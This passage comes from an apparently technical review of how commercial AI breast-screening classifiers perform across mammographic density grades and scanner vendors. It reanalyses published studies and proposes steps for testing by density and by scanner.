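| D | 16,154 | 144 | 76 | 52.8% (44.7–60.8) | 4.2 |

The sensitivities here come from the counts, in which interval cancers make up 11.8% of cancers in grade A and 47.2% in grade D. The paper's abstract gives 10.9% and 46.6%, which would make the sensitivities 89.1% and 53.4%.

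Women in grade D had 1.8 times as many cancers per head as women in grade A, but seven times as many interval cancers. A higher risk of cancer cannot explain that gap, most of which comes from cancers that the mammogram did not show or that grew between screens.

Radiologists did not make up for masking by recalling more women with the densest breasts. Among women in their fifties who had attended before, the recall rate was 1.8% in grade A, 3.1% in B, 3.6% in C and 3.2% in D.

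Density is also related to age and screening history. Women in grade D were on average almost five years younger than women in grade A, and 20% of them were attending for the first time, compared with 8% in grade A. First screens have a higher sensitivity, probably because they also detect cancers that have been growing for years. Among women in their fifties in grade D, screening found 76% of the cancers at a first visit and 53% at later ones. The larger share of first visits therefore slightly raises the overall sensitivity for grade D. Among returning women in their fifties, sensitivity fell from 94% in grade A to 81% in B, 70% in C and 53% in D, so age and screening history do not explain the decline.

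### Why leaving out interval cancers hides the loss

In August 2026, Marthe Larsen and colleagues at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health published a test of the commercial product Transpara 2.1 on 200,000 screening examinations, half from Siemens machines and half from Hologic. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture*, the AUC fell from 0.955 in the least dense group to 0.857 in the densest. These AUCs are based on 1,235 screen-detected and 368 interval cancers. When the researchers counted only the screen-detected cancers, the AUC did not differ significantly between density groups.

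A test that counts only screen-detected cancers leaves out most of the cancers that dense tissue hid from radiologists. This omission matters most in the densest breasts, where masking is worst. The rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, rose from 0.5 per 1,000 examinations in the least dense group to 3.1 in the densest.

A rough calculation shows how much of the fall in AUC this can explain. If the healthy women stay the same, the AUC for a mixture of cancers is the weighted average of the AUCs for its parts:

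AUC(all) = (1 − *s*) · AUC(screen-detected) + *s* · AUC(interval),

where *s* is the share of interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* covers 117,709 Norwegian examinations with 737 screen-detected and 200 interval cancers. The AUC of Transpara 2.1 was 0.976 for the screen-detected cancers and 0.928 for both kinds together. The formula then gives an AUC of about 0.75 for the interval cancers alone.

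If the classifier had these two AUCs, 0.976 and 0.75, at every density, the New South Wales shares of interval cancers would give it an overall AUC of 0.95 in grade A and 0.87 in grade D. That drop is close to the one Larsen's team measured. The calculation uses shares from another country and assumes that healthy women's scores do not depend on density, so it shows only that the mix of cancers could produce most of the drop.

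The older Transpara 1.7 had an AUC of 0.949 for screen-detected cancers and 0.908 for screen-detected and interval cancers together. By the same formula, this implies an AUC of about 0.76 for interval cancers alone. The newer version was clearly better at recognising cancers that radiologists had already found, but no better at recognising the ones they had missed.

In Larsen's test, Transpara gave its top score of 10 to 87% of screen-detected cancers in the least dense group and 93% in the densest, according to DenseBreast-info's *Reduced AI Performance in Dense Breasts*. It gave the same score to between 33% and 41% of interval cancers. DenseBreast-info concludes that AI could prevent at least that share of interval cancers, but it is safer to treat the figure as an upper limit, because a radiologist still has to accept the alarm and, as Warren and colleagues found in London, the AI often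 marks a different place from the one where the cancer later appears.

### Three more tests by density

*External Testing of a Commercial AI Algorithm for Breast Cancer Detection* (Graham-Knight, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used mammograms from 136,700 women in British Columbia that radiologists had graded for density. The AUC was 0.96 in grade A, 0.94 in B, 0.93 in C and 0.84 in D, significantly lower in D than in each of the other grades. *Detailed External Validation of A Commercial AI Algorithm for Breast Cancer Detection* (Sam, 2022), an early report on the same women, identified the product as Lunit's mammography software.

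The Canadian AUCs use one year of follow-up, in which radiologists found 92.6% of all cancers. Interval cancers were therefore a small part of the test, but the AUC was still lower in grade D. The study also compared the AI with radiologists, but only for all densities together, so it can't show which does better in grade D. The AI found fewer cancers than the radiologists at one year (89.4% against 92.6%) and about as many at two years (84.3% against 83.5%).

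Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model*, tested another Lunit product on 163,449 tomosynthesis examinations from Emory University, almost all from Hologic machines. Tomosynthesis should reduce masking. Lunit funded the work, and some of its staff were co-authors. The table gives the results at the product's standard threshold, with 95% confidence intervals.

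| Density grade | Cancers | AUC | Sensitivity | False positives among women without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.95 (0.92–0.97) | 73% (64–82) | 5% |
| B | 633 | 0.92 (0.91–0.93) | 77% (74–80) | 8% |
| C | 568 | 0.90 (0.88–0.91) | 71% (67–74) | 7% |
| D | 51 | 0.87 (0.82–0.92) | 62% (49–76) | 7% |

AUC fell with each increase in density from grade A to grade D. Sensitivity was lowest in grade D, and false positives hardly changed between B and D. Grade A had the highest AUC but lower sensitivity and fewer false positives than B, which happens when scores are lower in fatty breasts and one threshold applies to everyone. In the version of the study published in 2026, with 167,860 examinations, Brown-Mulry and colleagues report an AUC of 0.88 and a sensitivity of 63% in dense breasts, compared with 0.91 and 73% overall.

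These figures count only screen-detected cancers, yet they show a loss that the Norwegian test, counted the same way, did not. One possible reason is that radiologists recall women at different rates. At Emory they called about 15% of screens abnormal, while in New South Wales the recall rate for returning women was 3%. Radiologists who recall more women also find subtler cancers, and a classifier may miss some of those. Which cancers count as screen-detected therefore depends on the radiologists as well as on the women's breasts.

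The type of cancer may matter too. In the Emory data, the AUC was 0.80 for examinations with calcifications and 0.93 for those with masses. Calcium is brighter than glandular tissue, so it can remain visible where a mass is hidden. Screen-detected cancers in dense breasts may therefore be more likely to appear as calcifications, the type of finding this product handles worst. A table of density against type of finding would test this.

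*Screening mammography performance according to breast density* (Kwon, Chang and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI system with radiologists in South Korea, where dense breasts are common. Lunit staff took part in this study too. The cancer counts below are those that fit the published percentages.

| | Not dense | Heterogeneously dense | Extremely dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 18 | 66 | 59 |
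| Sensitivity, radiologists | 77.8% | 75.8% | 61.0% |
| Sensitivity, AI | 77.8% | 63.6% | 67.8% |
| False positives, radiologists | 13.5% | 22.1% | 25.5% |
| False positives, AI | 3.9% | 6.4% | 8.5% |
| AUC, radiologists | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| AUC, AI | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The AI's false positives more than doubled from the least to the most dense group, which did not happen at Emory. Its AUC and sensitivity were lower in both dense groups than in the other women, but neither fell steadily as density increased. The radiologists' false positives were high partly because the researchers counted BI-RADS category 3, "probably benign", as a positive reading.

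### Losing performance and losing to the radiologist

An AI classifier can perform much worse in dense breasts than in fatty ones and still outperform radiologists in dense breasts. In the Korean study, the AI's sensitivity was 10 points lower in women with extremely dense breasts than in those without dense breasts, while the radiologists' was 17 points lower. A buyer who compared only the AI's own results across densities would miss that it was 7 points more sensitive than the radiologists in extremely dense breasts. In the middle density category, it was 12 points less sensitive than they were.

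The AI and the radiologists were tested on the same women, so the comparison depends on the cancers that only one of them found. In the extremely dense group, the AI found 40 cancers and the radiologists 36. The published p-value of 0.346 fits a paired test in which the AI alone found 11 cancers, the radiologists alone found 7, both found 29 and both missed 12. If those counts are right, the two together would have found 47 of the 59 cancers, or 80%, but with more false alarms. In the heterogeneously dense group, the same reasoning gives 13 cancers that only the radiologists found and 5 that only the AI found.

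An older Norwegian study, *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (Koch, Larsen and colleagues, 2023), supports this. In the densest breasts, an earlier AI system flagged all of the screen-detected cancers and 48.6% of the interval cancers. Its sensitivity was 80.9%, against 62.8% for two radiologists. The AI's entire advantage came from interval cancers. These sensitivity figures also don't show how many healthy women the AI flagged, and a system that flags more healthy women than radiologists recall will usually find more cancers too.

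Larger studies have tested the AI as part of a reading procedure. Oberije, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, simulated this on 306,839 British examinations. Most of the researchers worked for the system's developer. The AI replaced the second human reader when it agreed with the first, and a second human decided the other cases. Two human readers found 7.6 cancers per 1,000 women in grades A and B and 8.9 in grades C and D. With the AI, the figures were 7.5 and 8.8. With or without the AI, a smaller share of recalled women had cancer in grades C and D than in grades A and B. The procedure therefore kept the existing difference between density groups.

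That result is weaker for grade D than it looks, because the study combined C with D. Only about 10% of the women in the combined group were in grade D. If the detection rate were the same in both grades, a fall of one third in D alone would lower the combined rate by about 3.5%, less than the study's 5% margin. The data also include only 377 interval cancers, or 1.2 per 1,000 examinations, although Britain screens women every three years. New South Wales recorded 1.8 per 1,000 within two years, so the British records are probably incomplete. The AI on its own flagged 41% of the recorded interval cancers, and the share was highest in dense breasts.

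The best evidence on AI-supported reading comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and that specificity was 98.5% in both groups. They describe the gain in sensitivity as consistent across breast density. In extremely dense breasts, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI support and 60% without.

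The 11-point gain in sensitivity in extremely dense breasts is based on few cancers. The interval cancer rates and overall sensitivities imply about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. The AI group's sensitivity of 71.1% in extremely dense breasts requires at least 38 cancers there (27 found). That would be 9% of the group's total, compared with 3% in grade D in New South Wales, so the true number is probably not much higher. With 40 cancers in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −10 to +32 points. The trial supports a benefit for women in general, with no sign that dense breasts are an exception, but it cannot show how large the benefit is in grade D. It also used one type of mammography machine and one AI system, so the figure may not apply to hospitals with other equipment.

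### The density grade is also a measurement

Every result in this section depends on who or what assigned the density grade. Radiologists assigned it in British Columbia and at Emory, and software assigned it in New South Wales, Britain and Larsen's Norwegian study. Like an AI score, the grade can shift between scanners and between programs, and when it does, a subgroup may contain different women.

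In Larsen's study, 6.7% of the Hologic examinations and 3.3% of the Siemens ones fell in the densest group. The median density was 7.8% of breast volume on Hologic and 6.7% on Siemens. Differences between the women may explain part of the gap, because the two vendors' machines stood in different centres and women examined on Hologic machines were more likely to live in cities. The figures therefore do not prove that the machine changes the measurement. Separating the two causes would require images of similar women, or of the same women, on both machines.

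The left and right breasts fell in different density groups in 18.5% of examinations (20.2% on Siemens and 16.7% on Hologic). Each woman has one screening result, so testers need a rule for assigning her a single density. Mistry and colleagues took the highest density in any image, while other programs use the average of both breasts. Tumours appear white on a mammogram, so a large one may push the breast into a higher density grade. Testers can check for this by grading women with cancer by the density of their other breast.

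In *Comparison of three algorithms to measure breast density on mammograms*, Peters, van der Waal and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial programs on the same images of 61,514 Dutch women, all taken on Hologic machines. One program, Volpara, offers two grading rules, one for the fourth edition of BI-RADS and one for the fifth.

| Program | Grade A | Grade D |
|---|---|---|
| Volpara, fourth-edition rule | 33.2% | 7.2% |
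| Volpara, fifth-edition rule | 10.7% | 8.4% |
| Quantra | 14.4% | 6.5% |
| iCAD | 23.5% | 3.1% |

The two Volpara rows come from the same measurements. The fourth-edition rule averages the density of the two breasts, while the fifth-edition rule uses the denser one and lowers the limit for grade A from 4.5% to 3.5%. Changing the rule alone put 760 more women in grade D and cut the number in grade A by two thirds.

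Weighted kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.725 to 0.826 between the programs. It penalizes a disagreement of one grade only one ninth as much as a disagreement between A and D, so it can be high even when two programs disagree about most of the women in one grade. Between iCAD and the fourth-edition Volpara rule it was 0.781, but iCAD put only 1,573 of Volpara's 4,418 grade D women in grade D, and nearly all the others in grade C.

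Automated and human density grades agree about as well as the programs do with one another. Mistry and colleagues cite a weighted kappa of 0.72 between their software and the programme's radiologists on 15,518 women. Radiologists can judge whether tissue could hide a tumour, while software grades the same image the same way every time but may be unable to grade some images. The Dutch researchers excluded 12,260 of 78,463 participants because nobody had kept the unprocessed images that the programs needed, and another 3,416 because a density result was missing.

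No density-grading program was clearly the right one. Peters and colleagues found that, compared with women in grade B, women whom only some programs placed in grade D had a raised risk of breast cancer similar to that of grade D women as a whole. Density grades also predict poorly which cancers screening will miss, with an AUC of only 0.57 to 0.60 for telling interval cancers from screen-detected ones. A result for grade D is therefore an average over women whose cancers vary greatly in visibility.

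Changing the density grading program can change a subgroup's sensitivity even if every mammogram is read the same way. Suppose that a second program used in New South Wales moved the densest women in grade C to grade D, and that these women had 300 cancers, of which screening had found 195 (65%). Sensitivity in grade D would rise from 53% to 61%, because the added cancers were easier to find than those already in the grade. Sensitivity in grade C would also rise, from 74% to 75%, because the cancers moved out were harder to find than those that remained. For the same reason, if one vendor's images produce more D grades than another's, a classifier can look better on that vendor's dense breasts.

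### Fixed cut-offs or percentiles for each vendor

A tester who grades by percentage density has to choose the cut-offs between grades. Larsen, Lynge and colleagues (2023), in *Mammographic density and interval cancers in mammographic screening*, used fixed cut-offs, with the densest grade, D, starting at 15.5% of breast volume. Fixed cut-offs preserve real differences between populations, so a region with more dense breasts has more women in grade D. But any shift in the measurement also moves women between grades. Cut-offs set for one software program also may not suit another. In the same Dutch women, median density was 5.6% with Volpara, which measures volume, and 9.5% with iCAD, which measures area.

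The alternative is to fix the share of women in each group. Larsen's team decided in advance that the densest group should hold 5% of all 200,000 examinations, and it ended up with 6.7% of the Hologic half and 3.3% of the Siemens half. If the team had instead taken the densest 5% on each vendor's machines, about 1,700 Hologic examinations would have left the group and about 1,700 Siemens examinations would have joined it. Setting percentiles separately for each vendor removes a shift caused by the machine, but it also hides any true difference in density between the women examined on each vendor's machines.

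Neither method is right in general, so a careful tester runs the analysis with both. If the classifier's performance drops by a similar amount in dense breasts under both, the finding does not depend on the grading. If the drop appears under only one, it reflects the density measurement more than the classifier. Programs that estimate density can also fail on another vendor's images, as Lu and colleagues' density classifier did.

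### Producing a density report

A report by density needs the following steps, in this order:

1. **Fix the density label.** State the program and version or the radiologists who graded, the type of image, the cut-offs and the rule for combining two breasts. Where possible, take the grade from a different product than the classifier under test, because one company's density and cancer programs may go wrong on the same images.
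2. **Show the distribution.** Give the share of women in each grade for every scanner vendor, and a full table of the software's grades against a radiologist's on a sample of women. A single kappa value is not enough.
3. **Count the cancers.** Give the number of screen-detected and interval cancers in each grade, and the length of follow-up.
4. **Report three measures for each grade.** These are the AUC, the sensitivity at the threshold that the hospital will use, and the share of healthy women flagged. Calculate the AUC with and without interval cancers.
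5. **Put the readers beside the AI.** Use the same women and the same cancers, and list those that only one side found.
6. **Check age and screening history.** Repeat the comparison among returning women in one age band, if there are enough cancers.
7. **Repeat with another density label.** Use a second program, or move the cut-offs.

Results for the four density grades are best kept separate, even though grade D is a small group. In New South Wales, sensitivity was 84% for grades A and B combined and 72% for grades C and D combined. The combined figures don't show that screening found only about half of the cancers in grade D.

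### Reading a wide interval in grade D

Subdividing grade D quickly leaves too few cancers to estimate sensitivity precisely. Among first-time participants in their sixties in New South Wales, grade D had five cancers, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 15% to 95%. Among returning women of the same age, grade D had 35 cancers, and the interval was 22% to 55%.

Even a wide interval can be informative. The Canadian AUC in grade D has an interval of 0.76 to 0.91. Its upper end is below the estimates for the other three grades, so a loss is very likely, but it could be small or severe. The sensitivity of 62% at Emory, with an interval of 49% to 76%, is compatible with no loss. The difference between grades A and D there is 11 points, with an interval from about −5 to +27. This difference is not statistically significant, but that does not show that performance is equally good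 in both grades. The same caution applies to the two densest groups in Larsen's study, whose AUCs did not differ significantly (p = 0.094).

Setting a limit on the acceptable loss in performance in advance, as Kelly and colleagues did, is more useful than testing for significance. If the confidence interval includes the limit, the result is inconclusive.

In the Korean data on extremely dense breasts, the AI's sensitivity was 6.8 points higher than the radiologists'. If a tester treats the AI and radiologist results as coming from separate groups of 59 women with cancer, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about −10.5 to +24 points. The result would then be inconclusive under a rule that the AI's sensitivity can be at most ten points lower than the radiologists'. A paired analysis, which uses the 11 cancers only the AI found and the 7 only the radiologists found, narrows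 the interval to about −7 to +21, and the AI passes. With a limit of five points, it would not pass under either analysis.

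## Measuring performance by scanner

Two women with equally dense breasts can get different AI scores because different machines took their mammograms. A test by scanner has to measure that difference and find out whether it changes which women the AI flags. The work has four steps:

1. Record the vendor, model and software version of every image from its header.
2. Compare the scores of healthy women on each scanner.
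3. Compare the AUC on each scanner.
4. Compare sensitivity and recall rate on each scanner at the threshold in use.

The steps are ordered so that those with the easiest data to get come first. Every examination has an image header and an AI score on the day it takes place, but the last two steps need women with cancer and a period of follow-up.

### Recording more than the vendor

The tester should copy the manufacturer, model name and software version from the DICOM header into the results file, together with the date, because a machine's software changes over time.

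Grouping results by vendor alone can hide differences between scanner models. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* (Bergan, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) compared two Norwegian sites that both used GE machines. The AI gave its top score to 94.8% of the screen-detected cancers in Stavanger (290 of 306) and 85.6% in Bergen (327 of 382). Bergen used only the Senographe Essential, while Stavanger used the newer Senographe Pristina from 2018. The gap is too large to be chance, but the scanner model may not be the cause, since the women and the radiologists may also have differed. Schurz and colleagues also found significantly different AUCs in the two Swedish regions with GE machines, although the women there were similar. They suspect the difference came from scanner models and software versions, which were spread unevenly between the women with cancer and the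 healthy women.

Exposure settings are also worth recording. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* covers 11 of the best models from an international competition and 28,278 screening mammograms, 324 of them from women diagnosed with cancer within a year. The settings were associated with differences of up to 10 percentage points in sensitivity and specificity for both the models and the radiologists.

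### Comparing the scores of healthy women

The St. Gallen study, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, is the clearest example of a scanner changing the scores. Marcel Blum and colleagues ran iCAD's commercial product ProFound AI 3.1, which gives each examination a score of up to 100, on 22,673 examinations from six Swiss screening sites in 2022 and 2023. The median score was 10 on the Siemens Mammomat Inspiration, 8 on the GE Senographe Pristina and 3 on the Philips MicroDose L50. About two thirds of Philips examinations scored 4 or less. These figures include women with cancer, but 99.4% of the women had no cancer diagnosis.

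Differences between the women screened on each machine did not explain the difference in scores. Radiologists graded 48% of the breasts imaged on Philips machines as density C or D, compared with 42% on Siemens and 51% on GE. After Blum and colleagues adjusted for density, age, first attendance, family history and earlier breast surgery, the mean score was 16.6 on Siemens, 15.8 on GE and 6.4 on Philips. However, each site used one scanner at a time, so the adjustment cannot separate the effect of a machine from the effect of its site. One site changed its scanner during the study, and comparing its scores before and after the change would come closer to isolating the machine's effect.

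The most useful single comparison between scanners is the share of healthy women who score at or above the threshold. Medians can mislead because the threshold lies in the upper tail of the scores. In St. Gallen, Siemens and GE scanners had different median scores, but almost the same share of women scored 23 or more (23.5% and 22.7%). On Philips scanners, the share was 5.0%.

This step needs few women. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% level, a tester needs about

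*n* = 7.84 · (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

women on each scanner. For 23.5% and 5.0%, that is about 50 women, or a day or two of screening. A smaller difference, such as 13.6% against 10.3%, takes about 1,500. By contrast, the sensitivities that went with the large St. Gallen gap were 90.5% on Siemens and 65.7% on Philips. Detecting that difference takes about 40 cancers per scanner, which means some 6,600 examinations at the Philips sites' cancer rate, and then a wait for interval cancers.

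Researchers can therefore find a shift long before they know its effect on cancer detection. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system live at 12 British sites, 9,266 examinations were enough for them to find a shift that required a new threshold.

### Equal AUCs can hide different results

The next step is to calculate the AUC separately for each scanner, so that women with cancer are compared only with healthy women examined on the same scanner. Setting a separate threshold for each scanner can correct a shift in scores but not a lower AUC.

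Riveira-Martin and colleagues tested Transpara 1.6 on 17,777 consecutive examinations at a single European institution, 68% from Siemens machines and 32% from Hologic. The AUC was 0.93 on Siemens and 0.92 on Hologic, and the researchers concluded that accuracy did not depend on the equipment. But the median score was 5.83 on Siemens and 4.86 on Hologic, and the results at the top score of 10 also differed.

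| | Siemens | Hologic |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 81 | 33 |
| AUC (95% confidence interval) | 0.93 (0.89–0.96) | 0.92 (0.86–0.96) |
| Sensitivity at a score of 10 | 90.1% | 81.8% |
| Healthy women flagged | 13.6% | 10.3% |

A smaller share of both healthy women and women with cancer reached the threshold on Hologic, as expected if all scores were a little lower there. The difference among healthy women is well beyond chance, but the difference in sensitivity could be due to chance. The AI flagged 27 of 33 cancers on Hologic against 73 of 81 in the comparison group, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −6 to +23 percentage points. The study had no information on interval cancers, so it counted only cancers that the radiologists had found.

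The paper's p-values for differences in AUC are no help in judging these comparisons. They all lie between 0.47 and 0.51, whether the difference is 0.0001 or 0.11, which suggests the researchers calculated them incorrectly. The difference of 0.11 was between examinations with a low and a high radiation dose on the Hologic machines (AUC 0.85 and 0.96). Its confidence interval, 0.003 to 0.23, excludes zero, which is some evidence of an effect of dose, although the paper calls the difference not significant. For the two vendors, the interval for the difference in AUC runs from −0.05 to +0.07, so the AUC could be moderately lower on either vendor's machines.

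Intervals this wide are normal for a single scanner. St. Gallen had 35 cancers imaged on Philips, and with that number, an AUC of 0.90 is uncertain by about 0.07 in either direction.

### One threshold or three in St. Gallen

Blum and colleagues next compared the results at a shared threshold with those at a separate threshold for each scanner. They chose each threshold by the Youden index,

*J* = sensitivity + specificity − 1,

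which is highest where the sum of the two measures is greatest. In the simulation, the AI alone decided whom to flag. The researchers counted 115 screen-detected cancers and 15 interval cancers diagnosed within a year.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 | 22,673 |
| Cancers | 74 | 21 | 35 | 130 |
| Median score of screen-detected cancers | 75 | 74 | 28 | 67 |
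| **Shared threshold** | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Women flagged | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% | 18.6% |
| Cancers flagged | 67 | 19 | 23 | 109 |
| **Separate thresholds** | 37 | 30 | 16 | – |
| Women flagged | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% | 12.7% |
| Cancers flagged | 65 | 19 | 27 | 111 |
| **Cancers found by two radiologists** | 62 | 20 | 33 | 115 |

At the shared threshold, the AI missed 12 of the 35 cancers on Philips, all of which the radiologists had found. This was hard to see in the overall figures, because the AI flagged 109 cancers in total and the radiologists had found 115. With separate thresholds, the AI flagged about 1,300 fewer women and two more cancers overall, with four more on Philips and two fewer on Siemens.

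Even with a separate threshold for Philips, the AI's detection there remained at 27 of 35 cancers, or 77%, compared with 88% on the other two scanners together. When the researchers left Philips out, the AI's simulated cancer detection rate was 4.97 per 1,000, slightly above the two radiologists' 4.85. They conclude that a programme may need to stop using an AI product on a particular scanner.

The study's 130 cancers are not quite enough to support that conclusion. At the shared threshold, sensitivity was 25 points lower on Philips than on the other scanners (95% confidence interval about 8 to 42). At separate thresholds it was 11 points lower (about −4 to 27), so the remaining loss could be due to chance. The sensitivities were also measured at different false alarm rates. The AI flagged 8.0% of the healthy women on Philips, 12.4% on Siemens and 16.9% on GE, and a lower threshold on Philips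 would have flagged more cancers. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 84.6% on Philips, 86.8% on GE and 87.7% on Siemens.

Twelve of the 15 interval cancers, which are usually harder for an AI to recognise, were imaged on Siemens scanners. Among screen-detected cancers alone, the AI flagged 58 of 62 on Siemens and 25 of 33 on Philips, a gap of 18 points, compared with 11 for all cancers. The AI therefore probably does worse on Philips, but how much worse is uncertain.

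Blum and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the same women they used to test them. The threshold with the highest balanced accuracy on the Philips images cannot do worse on those images than 23 does, even if the difference between them is pure noise. The study had too few cancers to set aside separate data for testing. The researchers got similar results from 10,000 bootstrap samples, but those samples were drawn from the same women. In London, where Warren and colleagues had more data, the AI developer set the threshold on 10,000 cases from each centre, and the researchers removed all those women before drawing the test sample.

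The Youden index adds to the instability when cancers are few because it gives one percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as one of specificity. On Philips, with 35 cancers and 5,729 healthy women, detecting one more cancer counts as much as avoiding 164 false alarms. On GE, with 21 cancers, it counts as much as avoiding about 244. A single cancer with an unusual score can therefore move the threshold a long way, and the number of false alarms the rule accepts to detect one more cancer depends on how many cancers a scanner happens to have.

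Thresholds also don't stop radiologists who see the scores from misreading them. A score of 28 was typical of a cancer on Philips scanners, but between 13% and 24% of all women scored at least that high on Siemens scanners. Radiologists in the programme read images from several scanners, and at first no one in the programme knew that the scores differed. A radiologist used to Siemens scores could dismiss a cancer on a Philips image because its score looked unremarkable.

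Blum and colleagues suspect that the product was trained on too few Philips images. According to an iCAD executive, its roughly six million training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The researchers could not test this explanation, and they list image positioning, exposure and the form in which the software received the images as other possible causes.

### Training on one vendor and testing on another

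Hickman and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to test whether the scanner vendors in the training data matter. They trained the same kind of network three times, each time on images from 2,169 British women. One training set was all Hologic, one was all GE, and the third had equal numbers from Hologic, GE and Siemens. The networks had to recognise women in the densest quarter, as measured by the Volpara density software. None of the women had cancer, and no woman appeared in more than one set.

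| Training images | Hologic test images | GE test images | Siemens test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| GE | 0.63 or 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.63 or 0.68 |

The figures are AUCs. The paper's summary lists the GE-trained network's two results on other vendors without identifying the vendor for each. Both networks were excellent on images from the vendor they were trained on. The Hologic-trained network was close to guessing on GE images but good on images from Siemens, whose detectors use selenium, as Hologic's do. The researchers could not tell whether the detector or the image processing caused the drops in performance, and they suggest repeating the experiment on raw images.

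Part of the performance loss may come from how developers prepare images, as it did when Lu and colleagues moved a density classifier from Hologic to GE images. A cancer classifier might not lose as much as a density classifier, since density depends more directly on overall image brightness.

To check whether the differences came from chance variation in training, Hickman and colleagues trained five more networks on separate sets of Hologic images. The networks' AUCs on the Hologic test set ranged from 0.974 to 0.982, with a standard deviation of 0.003. This variation is far smaller than the fall from 0.98 to 0.56. However, they tested these networks only on Hologic images, and networks that perform similarly on familiar images can differ more on unfamiliar ones.

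The network trained on all three vendors did best overall. It matched the Hologic-trained network on Hologic images and beat both single-vendor networks on Siemens images, but it did worse than the GE-trained network on GE images. The researchers' statistical test gave a 96% probability that it was better overall than the GE-trained network and a 75% probability that it was better than the Hologic-trained one. Its training data included only 723 women from each vendor, so the advantage did not come from more data. But the data covered every vendor in the test, including Siemens, and neither of the other networks was trained on Siemens images. The experiment is good evidence for training on every vendor a programme uses, but it did not test whether such a network would work on images from a fourth vendor. Developers can also try to make the images more alike before training, as *LUMINA* (2026)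 does by harmonising brightness across vendors.

A hospital waiting for a new scanner has no images from it, so a tester might simulate them. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) compares two kinds of simulation with real images from other scanners in the EMBED mammography collection. Models lost almost no performance on images with conventional simulated changes, but they lost substantial performance on the real images, by amounts that varied between scanners. The second kind of simulation uses a generative model to alter images as if another scanner had taken them. Results on these counterfactual images matched the direction of the real change in performance for 96% of the combinations of model and scanner, but understated its size. A drop in performance on simulated images can therefore warn of a problem, but a good result does not show that a model will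 work on the new scanner.

### Two large studies that found little difference

Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, tested Kheiron's AI product Mia on 275,900 examinations, simulating its use in place of the second human reader. The images came from Hologic machines in Leeds, GE in Nottingham, Siemens in Lincolnshire and IMS Giotto in Hungary. For every vendor, the cancer detection rate, recall rate, sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value were non-inferior to those of two human readers, meaning at most 10% worse in relative terms. Thirteen of the 15 authors were employees or paid consultants of Kheiron, though an outside research company ran the main statistical analysis.

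The simulation was a weak test of the AI on any scanner. When Mia and the first human reader disagreed, the researchers used the original decision of the radiologists who had settled the case or, if there was none, the second human reader's decision. Even if the AI had never flagged anyone, every screen-detected cancer that the first reader had flagged would therefore still have counted as found. The first reader had flagged 2,086 of the 2,310 screen-detected cancers, so the pair would have found 90.3% of them and come very close to passing.

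Mia's standalone results are more informative. On the three vendors in Britain, its sensitivity was between 76.9% and 79.9% and its specificity between 89.2% and 89.9%. Both were higher in Hungary (85.7% and 96.1%), but women there are screened every two years instead of three, so the study counted interval cancers over a shorter period. With 2,792 cancers in all, the British figures are good evidence that one product can perform almost equally on Hologic, GE and Siemens machines. However, each vendor's images came from a different centre, so differences between the women could have hidden a scanner effect. The study had no Philips images. Similar performance across vendors also doesn't guarantee similar performance across software versions. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on AI Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) found that Mia's recall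 rate changed with the software version on a single scanner model in Aberdeen.

The other study, *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* (Rothwell, Payne and colleagues, 2026), compared four models that predict future cancers, using mammograms radiologists had read as normal. It covers 112,621 British examinations and the 1,225 cancers diagnosed over roughly the next five years. The examinations came from two sites, one using the Philips MicroDose L30 and the other the GE Senographe Essential. The models were Mirai, iCAD ProFound AI Risk, Transpara Risk and a Google model, but agreements with the companies required the researchers to hide which model produced which results.

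| Model | AUC on Philips | AUC on GE |
|---|---|---|
| DL-1 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| DL-2 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| DL-3 | 0.62 | 0.68–0.69 |
| DL-4 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Only DL-3's performance differed significantly between the scanners. Each scanner had more than 500 future cancers, which makes the AUCs precise to about ±0.02, so the other three models cannot have performed much worse on one scanner than on the other. A hospital with Philips machines would want to avoid DL-3, but it can't tell which product that is because the product names are masked.

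The study tested how well the models rank women and provides little evidence about thresholds. Rothwell and colleagues flagged the highest 4% or 14% of each model's scores instead of using a fixed cut-off, so a hospital that applied one cut-off to both scanners could still flag too many women on one of them. The study also tested risk prediction, which is a different task from finding a visible cancer.

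*Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* tested Mirai in Mexican women. Its C-index, a version of the AUC that accounts for when cancers appear, was 0.63 on images from Hologic scanners, the brand it was trained on, and 0.55 on images from IMS scanners. The intervals, 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.7, are too wide to establish a difference.

### The same vendor can score higher or lower

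Philips images got lower scores than GE images in St. Gallen but higher scores in the Swedish data of Schurz and colleagues. All three products in the Swedish study also had a higher AUC on Philips images than on GE images.

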